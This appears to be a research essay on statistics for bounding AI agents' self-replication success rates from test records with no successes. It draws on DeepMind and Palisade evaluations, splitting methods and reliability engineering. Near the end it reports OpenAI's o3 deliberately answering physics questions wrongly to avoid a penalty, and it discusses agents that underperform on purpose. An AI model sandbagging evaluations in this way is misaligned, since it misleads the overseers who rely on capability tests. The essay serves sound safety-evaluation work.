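*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular adverse event. If all 20 attempts at a step fail, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 14%. For more than about 30 attempts, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. In Palisade's hacking test, three models never produced a working copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the upper limits are 3.5% for GPT-5.1 (85 runs), 6% for GPT-5 (47 runs) and 11% for Qwen3.5-35B (25 runs).

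A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so in the modified running example the 14% is also an upper limit for the whole chain. This limit holds whatever the agent's success rates at the other steps, as long as starting the model is necessary and the prepared state was no harder than the real one. If the four rates are drawn from beta distributions, as for the earlier intervals, the simulated products average 1.4%, and 95% of them are below about 4%. This calculation also uses the failures at the other three steps, but it depends on the priors and on a test of the last step from a state that the testers had to build because the agent never started a model itself.

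### A published clean sheet

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use "clean sheet" to mean a test record with no successes at any step. They reanalyse one that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for "Implement paper", one of DeepMind's self-proliferation tests. Agents running on the long-outdated Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made ten unaided attempts at each of four steps and failed all 40. Phuong and colleagues started from a uniform prior for each step and reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 for the probability that a complete run succeeds.

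After ten failures at a step, a uniform prior on its success rate becomes a beta distribution with a mean of 1/12. For four such steps, the mean probability of succeeding at all of them is (1/12)⁴, or one in 20,736. The reported bound is higher than this mean because it is set so that, given those priors, the true probability has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding it.

A confidence limit needs no prior. The evaluator looks for the largest product of four rates that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of a clean sheet. That product is largest when the rates are equal, so

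(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 8.8% for each step and 0.088⁴ = 0.006%, or about one in 16,600, for the chain. Multiplying the four separate 97.5% limits, which are 31% each, would give 0.9%. That limit is valid too, but it is 150 times as high as necessary.

The two methods differ by a factor of six because they guarantee different things. If the true probability were above the confidence limit, 40 failures would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Under the uniform priors, the chance that the true probability is above that limit is about 17%, not 2.5%.

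### More steps, smaller estimates

Dividing a task into more steps lowers the estimate even if the total number of failures stays the same. The next table shows this for 40 failures.

| Steps | Failures at each | Mean with uniform priors | 97.5% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 484 | 1 in 129 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 276 million |

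An evaluator could make the estimate as small as they liked by dividing the task into enough steps. Part of the decline in the third column comes from the uniform priors, under which each added step halves the expected success rate of the whole task before any testing.

Reliability engineers have tried to remove this effect by choosing priors for the parts that make the prior for the whole system uniform. For beta distributions, Halverson (1973) found in *Selection of Prior Distributions for Bayesian Reliability Assessment* that when two parts must both work and share the same prior, each part has to start with a negative number of imaginary failures, which tilts its prior towards success. *The negative log-gamma prior distribution for Bayesian assessment of system reliability* describes a family of priors for the parts that can give the whole system exactly any chosen prior from the same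 family, including the uniform one. In the four-step example with no successes, a uniform prior for the whole task raises the mean from one in 20,736 to about one in 7,700.

That is still far below the one in 42 for 40 failed complete runs. Most of the difference comes from treating the steps as separate obstacles, which is also why the confidence limit falls even when no prior is used. The extra factors are unjustified if the steps are not separate obstacles. For example, the same missing skill might make the agent fail at both installing the software and starting the model, and an agent with that skill would then probably pass both steps.

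### What 40 failures rule out

The first and third rows of the table compare 40 failed complete runs with 40 failed attempts at single steps. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit on the success probability is 8.8% from the complete runs and 0.006% from the step attempts. The step attempts seem to give a limit about 1,460 times as strict without requiring more attempts.

The whole gain depends on assumptions about dependence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived a limit that doesn't require them. Their application was software that shuts down nuclear reactors, where a flaw in the specification can cause the same error in two separately written programs. For the system mentioned earlier, which fails only when all its parts fail, the limit is ln(1/α)/N, where N is the total number of tests on the parts. Applied to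 replication, 40 attempts with α = 0.025 give a limit of ln(40)/40 = 9.2%. This is slightly above the limit for 40 complete runs because the formula is a conservative approximation.

No stricter limit is possible without further assumptions, because the steps may share a cause, such as a network that permits or blocks everything. If 8.8% of networks let the agent pass every step and the rest let it pass none, 40 step attempts on separate networks would all fail 2.5% of the time, yet the agent would replicate in 8.8% of complete runs. The 0.006% figure therefore holds only under the transport assumption.

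### From one run to a campaign

Even a 0.006% chance per run can add up over many runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many tries at single steps the agent could have before the record of no successes no longer ruled out a 1% chance of completing the task. At 97.5% confidence, the number is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

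For an agent that has an 8.8% success rate at each step and restarts after a failure, the earlier approximation gives nearly the same limit on tries as a more exact calculation. With B tries, a streak of four successes can begin at any of the first B − 3, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% up to 169 tries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated the risk more exactly with a computer search and reached 185. If the agent instead keeps its progress, it passes all four steps within 10 tries 0.8% of the time and within 11 tries 1.2% of the time.

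The next table shows how the permitted number of tries changes with the test record, using the simple argument for agents that restart.

| Steps | Failures at each | Tries if every failure means restarting | Tries if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of failures per step from 10 to 20 multiplies the permitted tries by 14 if the agent restarts, but by slightly less than two if it keeps its progress. The difference is much larger for very strict targets. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000 over a million tries, testers would need about 1,200 failures if the agent restarts and 16 million if it keeps its progress.

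Given the original record of no successes, 166 complete runs could be made before the upper limit on the probability of at least one success passes 1%. An intruder who goes unnoticed for ten days could make 480 half-hour runs, which would raise that limit to almost 3%.

These calculations apply only if testers fix the number of attempts at each step in advance and every attempt fails. If even one attempt succeeds, testers need a different calculation, such as Buehler's exact limit. The stated confidence is also invalid if testers decide which steps to count after seeing the results.

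### Estimating from human help

Phuong and colleagues had another method for steps that an agent never passed. In "expert best-of-N", the model proposes several next actions whenever it has to act, and software ranks them by the probability that the model assigned to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the option in position i, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success probability by

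1 / (i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as a prior for which option the expert will pick. If the expert picks a low-ranked option, the expert has supplied more information, so the estimate is lower.

Expert best-of-N can underestimate success because each pick contributes a factor of at most 1/2, even if every option on the list would have worked. Højmark and colleagues tested the method with 16 options per action on the same ten tasks they had used for milestones. In the easiest task, the agent had to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result, through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time without help, but expert best-of-N put its success probability at 0.4%. Eight first-place picks alone would give (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. On the refrigerant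 task, where the agent gave the right final answer in 91% of runs, the estimate was 0.2%.

The estimates were too low on all ten tasks, although Højmark and colleagues had left failed runs out of the average. No formula for converting the amount of help into a probability can fix this. If a task also required the agent to print "hello world" at the end, the real success rate would barely change, but the estimate would fall by at least half. An evaluator could give an easy task the same score as a hard one by adding enough trivial actions to it.

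A correct weight would compare how often the agent takes the chosen path by itself with how often it takes that path under the expert's guidance. Expert best-of-N measures neither frequency. It can still reveal abilities that unaided attempts miss, since a guided run may show that the model generates every action it needs and fails only at selecting them. But it takes a lot of an expert's time, and its estimate shouldn't serve as an upper limit.

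### Splitting a rare success into smaller advances

Some events in physics and biology are also too rare to observe in ordinary simulations. A common solution is to copy the most promising runs. The weighted ensemble method gives each run a weight and divides that weight among its copies, so that copying doesn't bias the estimate. *Unbiased Rare Event Sampling in Spatial Stochastic Systems Biology Models* (Donovan, Tapia and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to cell biology.

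Take the agent that never starts the model, and suppose that testers record two intermediate advances, installing the software and loading the weights into memory. They begin with 100 runs, each with a weight of 1%, and 10 install the software. They save those 10 states and continue each one ten times, with a weight of 0.1% per continuation. Five of these 100 continuations load the weights. The testers continue each of the five 20 times, with a weight of 0.005%, and 8 of the 100 new continuations start the model. The estimate is

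8 × 0.005% = 0.04%.

In this invented case, 300 partial runs produce eight successes, although ordinary attempts would succeed only once in 2,500.

Adaptive multilevel splitting, the method with rising score thresholds described earlier, doesn't need fixed advances. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that its estimate is unbiased however many low-scoring runs it replaces per round, as long as it draws the replacements from exactly the right distribution. Continuing an agent from a saved state only approximates such a draw, because the copies share everything that happened before the split.

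The method also needs a good score. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the ideal score is the agent's chance of eventual success from its current position. But at the start of a run, that chance is the probability the evaluator is trying to find. Training a model to predict it requires examples of success, and the evaluator has none.

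Asking an AI judge to score progress is risky too. In the software-repair experiments by Shen and colleagues, four leading models marked the first mistake in failed runs, but the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the marked points. The newest judges also marked mistakes in nearly all the successful runs they examined. A splitting method guided by such judgements could discard runs that would have succeeded.

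Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, altering a model's weights so that it produces the rare outcome more often, then multiplying each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. When the rare outcome was text containing particular tokens, with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below one in ten million averaged a factor of about 16.

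An error of that size may be acceptable when the alternative is an estimate of zero. But Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters on pieces of text, not on agent tasks. The ratio for a whole run is a product with one factor per token, so small differences can accumulate until a few samples dominate the estimate. The many commands and long outputs in a replication attempt would make this much worse. Splitting seems more practical for agents at present, provided that testers can restore the machine's state and define what counts as a real advance. If no run passes some level, the estimate is zero again, and testers need to add intermediate levels or use the upper limit for zero successes.

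### Zeros that say little about ability

All these calculations assume that a capable agent could have succeeded in the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough their detection methods were, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Evaluators who see no successes have similar reasons to check that a capable agent could have passed their test.

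Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples of problems in published evaluations. In some, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in one benchmark caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. A table of successes and failures shows none of these problems, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read the agents' logs.

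More failed attempts don't necessarily show that an agent can't complete a step, because a hidden fault in the test may make the step impossible. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance of such a fault and otherwise starts from a uniform prior for the agent's success rate. If there is a fault, the failures are not evidence about the agent, and its expected success rate stays at 50%. If there is no fault, 20 failures lower the expected rate to 4.5%. But 20 failures also raise the probability of a fault from 5% to 53%, so the expected rate across both cases is 28%. After 100 failures it is 42%, because the probability of a fault has risen to 84%.

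Testers can rule out many faults by doing the step themselves, in the same environment and with the same tools as the agent, and checking that the scoring program records a success. If this removes all doubt about the test, the expected success rate after 20 failures is again 4.5%. One demonstration can be more useful than a hundred extra attempts.

Refusals need separate treatment because a refused run contains no evidence that the agent would have failed if it had tried. GPT-5.1 refused in 42 of its 127 runs in Palisade's test, and counting those runs as failures would lower the 95% upper limit on its success rate from 3.5% to 2.3%. Kirgis and colleagues also describe "soft refusals", in which a model stops engaging without giving a reason. These are easy to mistake for inability, and an evaluator who can't tell the difference should calculate the limit without the doubtful runs. An agent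 that deliberately does badly is harder to handle, because its failures may look genuine and no formula based on counts can correct for them.

### Upper limits and forecasts

A developer who argues that an agent can't replicate, for example to justify releasing it, needs an upper limit. The argument has to hold even if the agent is as capable as the evidence reasonably allows. A forecaster predicting the number of replications needs a central estimate, because using the upper limit would systematically overstate the risk.

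For "Implement paper", which has no recorded successes, uniform priors give a probability of success with a median of roughly one in 140,000, a mean of one in 20,736 and a reported 97.5% bound of just under one in 2,700. The expected number of successes in 10,000 complete runs is the mean multiplied by 10,000, or about 0.5. Using the bound instead would give about 3.7. The true probability is equally likely to be above or below the median, but multiplying the median by the number of runs would understate the expected successes. The mean is higher because it includes the small chance that the agent is much more capable than its record suggests.

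Bishop and Povyakalo describe the same division in nuclear safety. Engineers can calculate a best estimate for mass-produced hardware from its long record of failures. For software that has passed every test, the best estimate would be a failure probability of zero, so they use a confidence limit instead. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station passed 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000. To claim with the same confidence that an agent replicates itself at most once in 1,000 attempts, testers using only complete runs would need about 4,600 failures and no successes.

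A forecaster can also use evidence that a uniform prior leaves out, such as how similar agents did at the step or how quickly newer models learned to pass it. If nine of ten comparable agents pass a step about half the time, ten failures by the next agent may point to a fault in the test rather than an unusually weak agent. A developer can use such evidence in a safety argument too, but only if the upper limit still holds when the comparison with other agents turns out to be misleading.
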